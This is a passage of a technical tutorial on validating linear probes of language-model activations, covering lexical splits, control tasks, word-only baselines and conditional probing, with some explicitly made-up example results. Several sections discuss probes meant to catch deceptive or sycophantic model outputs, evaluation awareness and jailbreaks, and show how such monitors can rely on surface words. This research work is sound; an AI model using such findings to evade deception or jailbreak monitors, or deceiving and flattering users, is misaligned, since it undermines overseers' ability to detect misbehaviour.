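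Suppose a researcher has 20 word pairs for the sentence "The meal was ..." and variations on it, with 50 carrier sentences per pair. Each round uses 12 word pairs for training, four for validation and four for testing. These are made-up results:

| Fold | Word pairs | Accuracy on each when held out (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delicious/disgusting, tasty/revolting, delectable/nauseating, appetising/sickening | 94, 92, 90, 88 | 91 |
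| 2 | excellent/terrible, superb/awful, wonderful/dreadful, marvellous/horrible | 97, 96, 95, 92 | 95 |
| 3 | pleasant/unpleasant, appealing/unappealing, satisfying/unsatisfying, remarkable/unremarkable | 80, 78, 74, 68 | 75 |
| 4 | beautiful/ugly, elegant/clumsy, inventive/predictable, generous/stingy | 90, 86, 84, 80 | 85 |
| 5 | fresh/stale, tender/tough, crisp/soggy, rich/bland | 76, 70, 62, 48 | 64 |

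The average accuracy is 82%, but it varies widely with the type of word. The probe does very well on general praise, worse when the negative word is a positive word with a prefix, and not much better than chance on words that describe the food. The 48% for "rich" and "bland" might be due to the word pair, since a rich meal isn't always a good one.

Treating the 2,000 texts as independent would again make the margin of error far too small, at 1.7 points. Treating the word pairs as independent gives 6 points. Folds are a more cautious unit because the researcher deliberately put similar words in the same fold. The five folds have means between 64 and 95, which gives a margin of about 16 points.

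In each round, the researcher should also test the same probe on new sentences containing its training words. Say it gets 99% of these right. Over the five rounds, every word pair appears three times as a training pair and once as a test pair. The 17-point gap therefore can't be due to harder words in one of the test sets, though the gap in the hypernym results might be. It also can't be due to a smaller training set, because both figures come from the same probes.

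After testing, the researcher can retrain on all 20 pairs, which will probably give a slightly better direction than the tested ones. With the earlier values of $|\delta|^2$ and $L^2$, the new direction's cosine with the shared effect would be 0.83, compared with 0.76 for 12 pairs.

### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure memorization directly. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can do better than chance only by memorizing words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Li and Subramani's random-label experiment was a control task, and its results for the middle of Gemma-2-2B give a selectivity of about 13 points.

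For one-word edit pairs, one could flip a coin for each word pair to decide which word counts as positive, and keep the result in all of its sentences. By the counting argument, logistic regression should be able to fit these labels almost perfectly. The difference-in-means direction does well too. If the difference vectors of different word pairs are unrelated, with a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{D}$, the direction puts the two members of a training pair in the right order with a probability of about

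$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{D/K}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $K$ the number of word pairs. For $D = 200$, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.07, this is 99.9% with 20 word pairs and still 84% with 200. On held-out word pairs it would be 50%.

A control task therefore measures memorization only if its test set contains the training words. Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, ran a control task whose test set contained none of them. They trained a linear probe on BERT activations to predict whether a verb allows a certain construction. For example, one can spray a wall with paint, but not pour a bowl with water. They used one vector per verb and split the verbs into four folds, so every test verb was new to the probe. Accuracy on the real task was 0.985 and selectivity was 0.420, so accuracy on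 the control task was 0.565.

The control score is about chance. Some 29% of the 343 verbs allow the construction, and the random labels followed the same proportions, so guessing "yes" 29% of the time would be right 58% of the time. Always guessing "no" would have scored higher, at about 71%, but that takes no knowledge of individual verbs. With 768 dimensions, about 257 training verbs and no regularization, this probe could have memorized every training label, but that was no help on the test verbs because the random labels of the training verbs contain no information about theirs. Yi and colleagues also tried fewer dimensions, less training data and regularization, but the linear probe's selectivity hardly changed and was at best 0.431, presumably because the control score was already at chance.

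Their 0.985 on new verbs rules out memorized verbs as the explanation, but the probe may have detected the construction in the sentences rather than a property of the verb. They computed each verb's vector from grammatical sentences alone, so only verbs that allow the construction could appear in it. A lexical split does not control for differences between carrier sentences, which is a reason to keep them identical, as one-word edits do.

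Low selectivity shows that a probe could have solved the real task by memorizing, but it may have relied instead on a feature that all the positive words share. Accuracy on held-out words is more direct evidence of what the probe learned.

### Holding out whole instructions

If a researcher has only one pair of honest and deceptive instructions to train a probe on, there is no other wording to test it on. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, wrote five wordings of such an instruction for a game in which a model knows a secret bit (0 or 1) and either an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu trained a probe on four wordings to predict whether the instruction was honest or deceptive, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each wording. The test also used new episodes, each with a particular secret and question.

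Four of the wordings contained an obvious contrast, such as "truth" and "falsehood", "correct" and "wrong", or "disclose" and "withhold". The fifth had no such cue words and differed only in how it told the model to map the secret to an answer. These are the AUCs in Gemma 2 9B:

| Layer | Held-out wording with cue words | Held-out wording without cue words |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.969–1.000 | 0.404 |
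| 16 | 0.825–1.000 | 0.501 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 32 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.974 |
| 42 (last) | 0.942–1.000 | 0.867 |

When Jayabahu trained the layer 8 probe on only one wording with cue words, its average AUC was 0.948 on the other wordings with cue words but 0.497 on the wording without them. The probe would probably have passed if all five wordings had contained cue words. At that layer, it seems to have learned something that "falsehood", "wrong" and "withhold" have in common. At layers 24 and 32, it had learned something more general. Jayabahu says this evidence is consistent with the probe relying on cue words but doesn't prove it, since other wordings could give the same pattern for a different reason. The wording without cue words was also the hardest to transfer to in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

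Holding out the episodes as well as the wordings can greatly lower a probe's AUC. Jayabahu also tested whether the instruction probe could detect when a model told to deceive actually did so. At the last layer, the AUC was 0.736 when training and test examples shared episodes, and 0.365 when both the episodes and the wordings were new. Some of the drop may be due to other differences between the splits, such as the amount of training data.

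The results also varied between runs by more than the margin of error for a single run. Three runs of the instruction test, with 300, 1,000 and 2,000 episodes, gave last-layer AUCs of 0.965, 0.849 and 0.897. The 95% interval for the first run, computed by resampling test episodes while keeping the same probe, was only 0.948 to 0.978.

### Removing keywords from ordinary text

Datasets of real messages have no edited word to hold out, but a researcher can remove test examples that contain telltale words. Lee and Kondor did this for several safety monitors. For each concept they trained a classifier on word and phrase frequencies alone, found its 50 most predictive words, and removed every test example that contained any of them. They compared this classifier with probes that they had trained on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred to a smaller Qwen model without new labels:

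| Concept | Word frequencies: all examples | Word frequencies: keywords removed | Probe: all examples | Probe: keywords removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.951 | 0.969 |
| Sentiment | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.966 | 0.944 |
| Moderation | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.836 | 0.907 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.982 | undefined | 0.934 | undefined |

The AUCs of the probes fell only slightly or rose, so these probes don't depend on the 50 keywords. The figure for moderation is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.72 to 1. For jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, the procedure removed every positive example, because every jailbreak attempt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words. The dataset therefore can't show whether a probe detects anything else. One-word edit pairs always have this problem, because every text in them contains an edited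 word.

This test is weaker than a lexical split in one respect, because the probes could still learn the keywords in training. Lee and Kondor removed them only from the test set, and words with similar meanings remained there unless they were among the 50 removed. A stricter version, which balanced the vocabulary of positive and negative test examples, lowered the toxicity probe's AUC to 0.852 and the jailbreaking probe's to 0.778.

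### What new words share with old ones

A probe trained on "delicious" and "superb" but not "exquisite" can still benefit from their similarity, since the static embeddings of all three words are probably close. If the probe has learned to detect words with pleasant meanings, it will classify "The meal was exquisite" correctly without detecting whether the sentence praises the meal. Success on held-out words therefore shows that the probe did more than memorize individual words, but it may still be detecting what words mean regardless of context. The layer-8 probe in Jayabahu's experiment likely did this, since it transferred well between instructions with different cue words and failed on instructions without them.

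In the dot products above, a lexical split removes the $L^2/K$ term, which comes from particular words, and keeps the $|\delta|^2$ term, which includes the meaning those words share.

Stricter grouping helps only up to a point. One could train the probe on words about taste and test it on words about service, such as "courteous" and "rude". If accuracy drops sharply as the held-out words become less similar to the training words, the probe probably relies on close neighbours. If accuracy stays high, the probe has learned something broader, but that could still be just whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant. A classifier trained only on the static embeddings might do just as well on the same held-out words, so any lexical split should include that comparison.

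## Comparing the probe with baselines that see only the word

A word-only baseline is a classifier that receives only the edited word, such as "exquisite" in "The meal was exquisite." If it labels the sentence as reliably as the activation probe does, the test gives no reason to think that the probe responds to the sentence rather than the word alone. A probe for a property of the passage should therefore outperform this baseline, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the baseline receives as input.

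### From keyword lists to input embeddings

The simplest baseline is a keyword list. A person writes down some cue words, and the classifier checks whether the text contains any of them. A one-hot baseline receives the identity of the edited word and learns a weight for each word. A bag of words does the same with counts of every word in the text. TF-IDF is a bag of words that multiplies each count by a weight that is larger for rarer words, typically

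$$\log\frac{\text{number of texts}}{\text{number of texts that contain the word}}$$

Static embeddings add information about meaning. GloVe embeddings (2014) are built from counts of which words occur near each other in a large corpus, so they don't depend on the model under study. The model's own input embeddings are the vectors passed to its first layer.

| Baseline | Score on edited words missing from training | What a tie with the activation probe would show |
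|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Depends on the list | A few cue words that a person can name are enough |
| One-hot word identity | Chance | A memorized list of words and labels is enough |
| Bag of words or TF-IDF | Chance, if the carriers are identical | Word choice is enough, in the edit or in the carrier |
| GloVe | Often above chance | The word's general meaning is enough |
| Input embedding | Often above chance | The model's layers have added nothing that helps on this test |

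If the probe ties with a baseline that sees only the word, the test can't show whether the probe uses only the word or does something better.

No probe can beat the one-hot baseline on the training words, so these comparisons need a lexical split, which tests on new words. The one-hot baseline then drops to chance because it has no trained weight for those words, and the main baselines to beat are the two kinds of static embedding. Word counts should also drop to chance. If they don't, some other word differs between the members of a pair, like "an" and "a" in the honest and deceptive instructions, and the pairs need correcting.

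A baseline that uses counts of character sequences is worth adding. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with four text-only classifiers, based respectively on single words, single words plus adjacent word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length. The character classifier was the best of the four. With one-word edits, such a classifier would show whether a prefix shared by training and test words has leaked across a lexical split.

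A baseline with richer input can score lower than one with simpler input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorts questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of the kinds of thinking a question demands. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. TF-IDF was right 73% of the time and sentence embeddings 62%, so it is safer to run several baselines and compare the probe with the best one.

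The baseline also needs enough training data. In a test by Lee and Kondor, TF-IDF detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.904 when trained on about 5,000 labelled examples, but 0.836 when trained on 500. A classifier on static embeddings has even less to learn from, because twelve word pairs give it only 24 different inputs, however many sentences the researcher writes. Adding a published list of positive and negative words to its training data would make it a stronger baseline, provided the list leaves out the test words.

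### Where to read the input embedding

Many probes read the activation at the last token, and software usually provides the input embedding at that position as "layer 0". Using this embedding as the baseline is a mistake. Both meal sentences end in the same full stop, so a probe on its embedding can only perform at chance. Almost any later layer then looks like a great improvement, even if attention has only copied the adjective to that position. Chat models have the same problem, because the last token of a prompt is often the same formatting marker every time.

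The baseline therefore has to use the embedding at the edited word. If the word splits into several tokens, one can average their embeddings or join them into a longer vector. Averaging the embeddings of the whole text also includes the word, but in a long text the word is only a small part of the average.

Even at the right position, the input embedding may understate how strongly the word's identity shows in later activations. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measures how much lexical identity distorts a metric of overlap between features. In every left-to-right model, the distortion was larger in the first layer's feed-forward part than in the raw embeddings. In BERT and ELECTRA, which are bidirectional, it was smaller there than in the embeddings but persisted in all layers. A probe can therefore beat the embedding baseline partly because early layers make the word itself easier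 to read.

### "Day to day" and "plastic to plastic"

In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) combined a lexical split with a static-embedding baseline. They studied English phrases such as "day to day" and "face to face", in which a noun repeats around "to" and the whole phrase has its own meaning. Their negative examples contain the same pattern by accident, as in "sticking plastic to plastic". They took natural sentences from a large corpus, kept at most 20 per noun, and put no noun in both the training and test sets.

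Their linear probe reads BERT's activation at "to". This token is the same in every example, so its input embedding would have been useless as a baseline. Instead, they gave a separate classifier the GloVe embeddings of the nouns. This classifier was right about 68% of the time, well above chance, because certain nouns, such as units of time and parts of the body, are especially common in these phrases. The BERT probe's accuracy passed 90% by layer 5. A control classifier with a random label for each noun stayed near chance.

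In a harder task, the classifiers had to distinguish two meanings of the phrase, succession ("moment to moment") and juxtaposition ("chest to chest"), from each other and from the accidental cases. The probe correctly identified nearly 80% of the examples in each class. The GloVe classifier correctly identified about 54% on average, and guessing would average 33%.

This is good evidence that the probe uses more than the nouns. It is weaker evidence that the probe recognises the construction, because the GloVe classifier received none of the surrounding words. A verb such as "sticking" suggests that "plastic to plastic" is accidental, and BERT's representation of "to" could include that information. Scivetti and Schneider also note that the accidental cases generally have a different sentence structure.

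They therefore tested the same probes on scrambled phrases, such as "to room room" for "room to room". In layers 1 to 3, the probes often classified these as genuine, and performance was best at layer 9. So an early-layer probe can do well on natural sentences with new nouns and still respond largely to which words are present.

### Emotions and moral questions

In other studies the probe's lead over the baseline is much smaller. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) trains probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to identify which of ten emotions a short description of a situation expresses. It averages the activations over all tokens at every level, including the input embeddings, so its embedding baseline uses every word.

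| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out descriptions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe on input embeddings | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

A classifier that sees only the words thus achieves more than four-fifths of the layer 11 probe's improvement over guessing. The probe's lead also depends on the emotions being compared. The probe distinguished sad from devastated descriptions with 75.5% accuracy, against 66.7% for TF-IDF, but for afraid and terrified it scored 60.3% and TF-IDF scored 61.4%. A probe that leads overall may therefore add nothing for the particular distinction a researcher cares about.

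Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a direction that separates two ways of asking a moral question. Questions of one kind follow the template "Given the social rule that [norm], is this action acceptable?" The others begin "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Shi trained the probe on 720 such questions, then tested it on 240 more from the same templates and on 32 hand-written ones with new phrasings. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B:

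| Classifier | Same templates | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| TF-IDF, single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| TF-IDF, with word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Activation probe, layer 10 | 1.000 | 0.594 |

The probe's perfect score on the original templates is uninformative because a word-count baseline also scores perfectly. On the new phrasings, Shi reports that the probe leads the weaker TF-IDF baseline by 0.156, but it leads the single-word baseline by only 0.094, or three questions out of 32. The probe got 19 right, and random guessing would do at least that well nearly one time in five.

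Keyword matching got 24 questions right, more than the probe did. Shi explains that a question needs some words to show whether it is about rules or outcomes, so rewording can't remove every cue word. Shi therefore claims only that the probe generalizes beyond the word statistics of its templates, but 32 questions are too few to establish even that.

Another of Shi's tests suggests that the probe relies on wording. When Shi left one data source out of training at a time, the probe scored 0.90 to 1.00 on three sources and 0.517 on the fourth, in which both kinds of question begin with the same sort of clause. The direction trained without that source still had a cosine of 0.835 with the direction trained on all the data, so a high cosine between two directions evidently doesn't guarantee that either one works on a given set of texts.

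### Why subtracting scores misleads

The difference between the probe's score and the baseline's can overstate or understate how much the model has added to the information in the words.

Suppose the adjective gives the right sentiment for 80% of test sentences and the wrong one for the other 20%. Let $x = 1$ for a pleasant adjective and $x = -1$ for an unpleasant one. Suppose also that an activation contains a number $r$ that equals the true sentiment, $1$ or $-1$, in the sentences where the adjective is misleading, and zero in the rest. A probe on $r$ alone gets the misleading sentences right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 60%. Subtracting the word's accuracy from the probe's gives $60 - 80 = -20$ points, which makes the activation look worse than the word. But $r$ contains exactly the information the word lacks, and a classifier that uses the sign of $x + 2r$ is always right.

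Equal accuracies also don't show whether two classifiers get the same words right. For example, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* reports an accuracy of 0.88 for predicting parts of speech in Llama-3-8B, both from the input embeddings and from features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from layer 30. (A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few components out of many.) The raw activations of layer 30 gave 0.92.

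Positive differences are ambiguous too. The emotion probe at layer 11 is 9.1 points more accurate than the one on input embeddings, so it must be right on at least 9.1% of all descriptions where the embedding probe is wrong. That share could be as high as 45.5% if the layer-11 probe is also wrong on some descriptions that the embedding probe gets right.

A probe's small lead over a baseline may come from information the baseline lacks. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares activation probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with TF-IDF on the model's responses. For Gemma, TF-IDF reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes, and the paper accepts that the probe may rely partly on surface features. For Llama, TF-IDF reached 0.84 to 0.88, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below the probes, and the paper concludes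 that the probe captures at least some structure not evident from the text alone. But activations on a response normally also reflect the user's message, and TF-IDF treats "superb" and "exquisite" as unrelated. Either difference could produce a lead of this size even if the probe does not detect sycophancy itself.

### Conditional probing

A better comparison gives the word to both classifiers. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline $B$ alone and another on $B$ joined to the activation $h$, and compute

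$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

The zeros replace the activation and keep the two inputs the same length. Because both probes receive the word, the activation's score doesn't depend on whether the activation also encodes the word. In the example above, conditional probing gives $100 - 80 = 20$ points.

If performance means the average log-probability of the correct label, the difference estimates a quantity called conditional $\mathcal V$-information. Here $\mathcal V$ is the family of classifiers that the researcher allows, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$ once the best classifier in the family has used $B$ is

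$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[B](Y)\big]$$

where $f[B](Y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the correct label, and "inf" means the lowest value that any classifier in the family can approach. The information that the activation adds, written $I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y \mid B)$, is the fall in this uncertainty once the classifier also receives $h$:

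$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid [B; h])$$

The result is in bits. For example, if the probe that sees only the word always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, it leaves $-\log_2 0.8 = 0.32$ bits of uncertainty. If adding the activation raises the probability to 0.95, only 0.07 bits remain, so the activation adds 0.25 bits of information.

Ordinary mutual information measures what a classifier of unlimited power could extract, so processing a text cannot increase it. For example, giving every sentence its own arbitrary number would preserve all the information in the sentence, but no linear probe could find the sentiment in that number. $\mathcal V$-information measures only what a restricted family of classifiers, such as linear probes, can extract. It can therefore increase from one layer to the next when a layer makes a property easier for those classifiers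 to read.

For one-word edit pairs, the procedure could be as follows:

1. Take $B$ from the input embedding at the edited word and $h$ from the layer and position under study.
2. Rescale the entries of both to the same variance, so that the penalty on large weights doesn't favour whichever has larger numbers.
3. Train a probe on $[B; 0]$ and another on $[B; h]$ with the same examples, and choose the penalty for each on validation words.
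4. Compute the average $-\log_2$ probability of the correct label on the test set for each probe, and subtract the result for $[B; h]$ from the result for $[B; 0]$.

When the test reuses the training words in new sentences, conditional probing will give a result close to zero for any activation, because the copy ceiling is already 100%. It becomes informative when the test contains new words, or when the word alone doesn't determine the label in either the training or the test set.

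The theory guarantees that extra information never hurts only if the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Under a lexical split, where the test words don't appear in training, the larger probe can overfit and do worse than the smaller one. It can also do better merely because a later layer groups pleasant words more neatly than the input embedding does. A positive result under a lexical split therefore shows that the activation improves on the embedding, but the improvement could still be in how it represents context-free meaning.

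Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with one layer of static embeddings and two contextual layers. These are some of their results in bits:

| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Subtraction: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
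| Sentiment of the sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's makes layer 2 seem to contain noticeably less information about parts of speech than layer 1, but conditional probing halves the gap. In RoBERTa, a model with twelve contextual layers, subtraction suggests that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available from the static embedding decays, while information that depends on context remains accessible in much deeper layers. For sentiment, the two methods gave nearly the same results, so the correction hardly matters for some properties.

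*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) extends the idea by letting the researcher choose a baseline to suit the question, instead of always using a layer of the model. It also adds a ceiling, which is how well the full input can predict the property. A score of 0.6 is impressive if the baseline is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.65, but much less so if the baseline is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95.

### Control functions

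Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, approach the same comparison with ordinary mutual information. A control function $c$ takes an activation and returns something simpler, such as a static embedding of the word at that position. (It is different from a control task, which gives words random labels.) The gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the property $T$ when a classifier receives the full activation $R$ instead of $c(R)$:

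$$\mathcal G(T, R, c) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

In theory the gain is never negative, because the activation at a word determines which word it is. For the same reason, the gain equals the information that the activation adds once the word is known, so subtraction would measure that information correctly if the classifiers were perfect. Real classifiers are imperfect, and Pimentel and colleagues got negative gains for some languages even though they trained multi-layer neural networks and picked the best of 50 for each estimate.

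They predicted parts of speech from BERT in eleven languages and used two control functions. One returns a fastText embedding, a static embedding that also uses parts of words. The other starts from a one-hot code, which only identifies the word.

| Language | Gain over fastText (bits) | Gain over one-hot (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 |
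| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 |

BERT did better than one-hot codes in all eleven languages, but better than fastText in only five. In Turkish, fastText, a static embedding that captures word endings, did better than BERT, so a comparison with one-hot codes alone would wrongly suggest that context contributes a lot. One-hot codes are particularly weak for languages with many word forms, because many test words are missing from the training data. For labels of grammatical relations, which depend more on the sentence, BERT did better than fastText in every language, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

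Pimentel and colleagues add that, with perfect classifiers, the gain would measure how much a sentence reveals about the property beyond what the word reveals, which is a fact about language and not about BERT. The gain is therefore a useful check on a dataset. It is zero by construction in one-word edit pairs, so if it is large in natural text, the edits leave out most of what makes the property hard to detect.

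### Comparing the directions themselves

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy for different reasons, so one can also compare the probe direction with the word vectors directly. At the position of the edited word, the residual stream starts from the static embedding, and the difference-in-means direction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\delta_\ell = \delta_0 + \text{(average difference in what the layers add)}$$

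where $\delta_0$ is the average difference between the static embeddings of the positive and negative words. A high cosine between $\delta_\ell$ and $\delta_0$ means that the direction is still mostly the difference between the words' embeddings. For comparison, one should compute the cosines between $\delta_\ell$ and embedding differences from unrelated word pairs.

In this comparison, the weights of a logistic regression are harder to interpret than the difference-in-means direction. If the researcher rescaled the activations before training, the weights apply to the rescaled entries, and Shi divides each weight by that entry's standard deviation to return to the original space. Even then, the weights depend on correlations between entries, so a probe that identifies the word perfectly may not point along the embedding difference.

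One can also ask which tokens the direction promotes. The unembedding has a row $u_t$ for each token $t$, and $u_t \cdot v$ is roughly how much adding the direction $v$ to the last layer would raise that token's score. Sorting the vocabulary by this number gives a list of words for each end of the direction. For earlier layers, the list ignores everything that later layers would do to $v$. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe a correction called the J-lens, which ranks tokens by

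$$u_t^\top\, \Gamma\, J_\ell\, v$$

$J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final activations at the same and later positions, and $\Gamma$ contains the scaling factors of the model's final normalization.

If "delicious" and "superb" are at the top of the list but near-synonyms that were not in the training pairs are far down, the direction probably encodes particular words. If the list is full of pleasant words, the result is ambiguous, because a direction for praise would presumably also promote them. The method also works poorly for words that split into several tokens. Gong and colleagues point out that it can return "black" when the activation represents "black hole".

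### Why a low cosine doesn't clear the probe

At a deep layer, the probe can still encode the word even if its cosine with the embedding difference $\delta_0$ is close to zero. Suppose the layers apply the same rotation $Q$ to every word's embedding, so that a word with embedding $e$ contributes $Qe$. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so a linear probe can separate the words exactly as well as before. Yet if $Q$ is a quarter turn in a plane that contains $\delta_0$, the cosine between $Q\delta_0$ and $\delta_0$ is zero.

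Real models may do something more complicated than a simple rotation. Rizwan and colleagues found that token identity becomes harder to decode in the middle layers. A rotation can't explain this, because their probe learned a separate linear map for each layer and so could undo one. They suggest that the middle layers temporarily re-encode the words in a form that is harder to read linearly but still influences similarity. So considerable lexical residue may remain even when the cosine is low and an attempt to decode the word fails.

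A fairer comparison uses a word vector from the same depth. One could fit a linear map from static embeddings to activations on a few thousand other words, apply it to $\delta_0$ and compute the cosine with the result. Gong and colleagues' work suggests another way to get such a vector. They ask a model to remember a concept, follow this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." and read the concept from the activations on that sentence after subtracting the usual activation at each position. To test the method, they split 500 single-token words into fragments, such as "air" and "port", and compared each resulting vector with the J-lens directions of all 500 words. The correct word was the closest match at least 98% of the time in all five models.

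A researcher could put "delicious" and "disgusting" into a prompt where nobody praises or criticises a meal, then subtract one vector from the other at the probe's layer. A high cosine between this difference and the probe direction would suggest that the probe responds to the mere presence of the word. A low cosine would be stronger evidence against that explanation than a low cosine with the input embeddings, though the model may also represent a word differently depending on its role in the sentence.

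### When the property really is in the words

A strong baseline doesn't necessarily count against a probe. Pimentel and colleagues conclude from their small gains that most of the information needed to identify parts of speech is in the words themselves. Lee and Kondor likewise attribute the high TF-IDF scores for toxicity and jailbreaking to distinctive vocabulary such as slurs and injection patterns. If toxic messages mostly contain slurs, a good detector should respond to slurs, and a probe that only matches TF-IDF may be working properly.

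For detection, if word counts work as well as the probe on the messages that matter, one can use them and save the compute needed to run a probe. But a tie between the probe and the word counts doesn't support the claim that the model represents toxicity rather than slurs.

The objection is also stronger for some properties than for others. People rarely use the word "deceptive" when they lie, so if a word-only baseline detects dishonesty well, that reflects how the researcher wrote the dataset more than how people lie.

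Looking at which words the baseline relies on can help tell the two cases apart. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a dataset for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. A bag of words separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993. The telltale words for tests included "choice" and "choices", and those for ordinary use included "write" and "message", because the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests from users. These words have little to do with being tested as such. (Noël cautions that the bag of words learned from this dataset's labels while the probes did not, so the figure doesn't show that word counts beat the probes.)

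Noël also measured how well a direction with no content does on the same prompts. Given difference vectors $d_i$ from $n$ pairs, one multiplies each by a random sign $s_i$ before averaging:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, d_i, \qquad s_i = \pm 1$$

Randomizing the signs removes the connection with the label but keeps the rest of the method the same. The published score for each model was the largest distance of the AUC from 0.5 at any layer, and directions with random signs reached 70% to 116% of that score. Taking the best layer and ignoring whether the AUC is above or below 0.5 lets even a meaningless direction score well on prompts that differ so much on the surface.

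A researcher can also train the baseline on their own dataset and test it on text from elsewhere. If the property is lexical, the same words should predict it there. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains a TF-IDF classifier and an activation probe on synthetic conversations and tests both on other datasets, where TF-IDF does significantly worse. The words that marked high stakes in the synthetic conversations were evidently not enough to identify it in the other datasets. For one-word edit pairs, the equivalent baseline would be a classifier trained on the edited words' embeddings and applied to the average embedding of each natural text. If it does as well as the probe on those texts, the property may be largely lexical there, or the probe may have failed to learn anything beyond the words.

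## Testing cases where the word and the property come apart

A probe can pass a lexical split and outperform the word-only baselines even if it doesn't capture how the edited words are used in the sentence. To detect this, we need sentences in which the word doesn't match the property, such as "The meal was not disgusting at all."

### Four cells and two contrasts

A crossed design sorts test texts by whether they contain the word and whether they have the property. For a probe meant to detect complaints about food, the four cells could look like this:

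| | The writer is complaining | The writer is not complaining |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains "disgusting"** | The meal was disgusting. | The meal was not disgusting at all. The word "disgusting" has ten letters. |
| **Doesn't contain it** | I sent it back after one bite. | I asked for a second helping. |

Take the probe's average score in each cell. Write $s_{11}$ for texts with both the word and the property, $s_{10}$ for the word alone, $s_{01}$ for the property alone and $s_{00}$ for neither. The word effect $W$ is the difference the word makes when the property stays the same, averaged over the two columns. The property effect $P$ is the difference the property makes when the word stays the same:

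$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11}-s_{01}) + (s_{10}-s_{00})\big], \qquad P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{11}-s_{10}) + (s_{01}-s_{00})\big]$$

Adding and subtracting these gives

$$s_{11}-s_{00} = W + P, \qquad s_{01}-s_{10} = P - W$$

One-word edit pairs come only from the cells where word and property agree, so they measure the sum $W+P$ and can't show how it divides. In the two mismatched cells, the probe ranks complaints without the word above harmless sentences with it only if $P$ is larger than $W$. If the word has the larger effect, the probe does worse than chance there. (The second text of a training pair usually contains an opposite word such as "delicious", so in training $W$ covers exchanging one word for another and not just adding one.)

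For dishonesty, the mismatched cells matter most in practice, because liars rarely mention deception and most texts that mention it are not lies.

### A probe that passes a lexical split and fails here

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on twenty word pairs that include neither "disgusting" nor "delicious". It gives "The meal was disgusting." a score of 2.4 and "The meal was delicious." a score of −2.6, where anything above zero counts as a complaint. So it passes a lexical split on this pair. These are its scores in the crossed design, again made up:

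| Sentence | Word | Complaint | Score | Probe is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meal was disgusting. | yes | yes | 2.4 | right |
| The meal was not disgusting at all. | yes | no | 1.6 | wrong |
| The word "disgusting" has ten letters. | yes | no | 2.0 | wrong |
| I sent it back after one bite. | no | yes | −0.6 | wrong |
| I asked for a second helping. | no | no | −1.0 | right |

The two sentences with the word alone average 1.8, so

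$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2.4+0.6)+(1.8+1.0)\big] = 2.9, \qquad P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2.4-1.8)+(-0.6+1.0)\big] = 0.5$$

The word affects the score almost six times as much as the complaint does. It raises the score by about the same amount whether the sentence is a complaint (3.0) or not (2.8), as we would expect if the probe responds to the word separately from the rest of the sentence.

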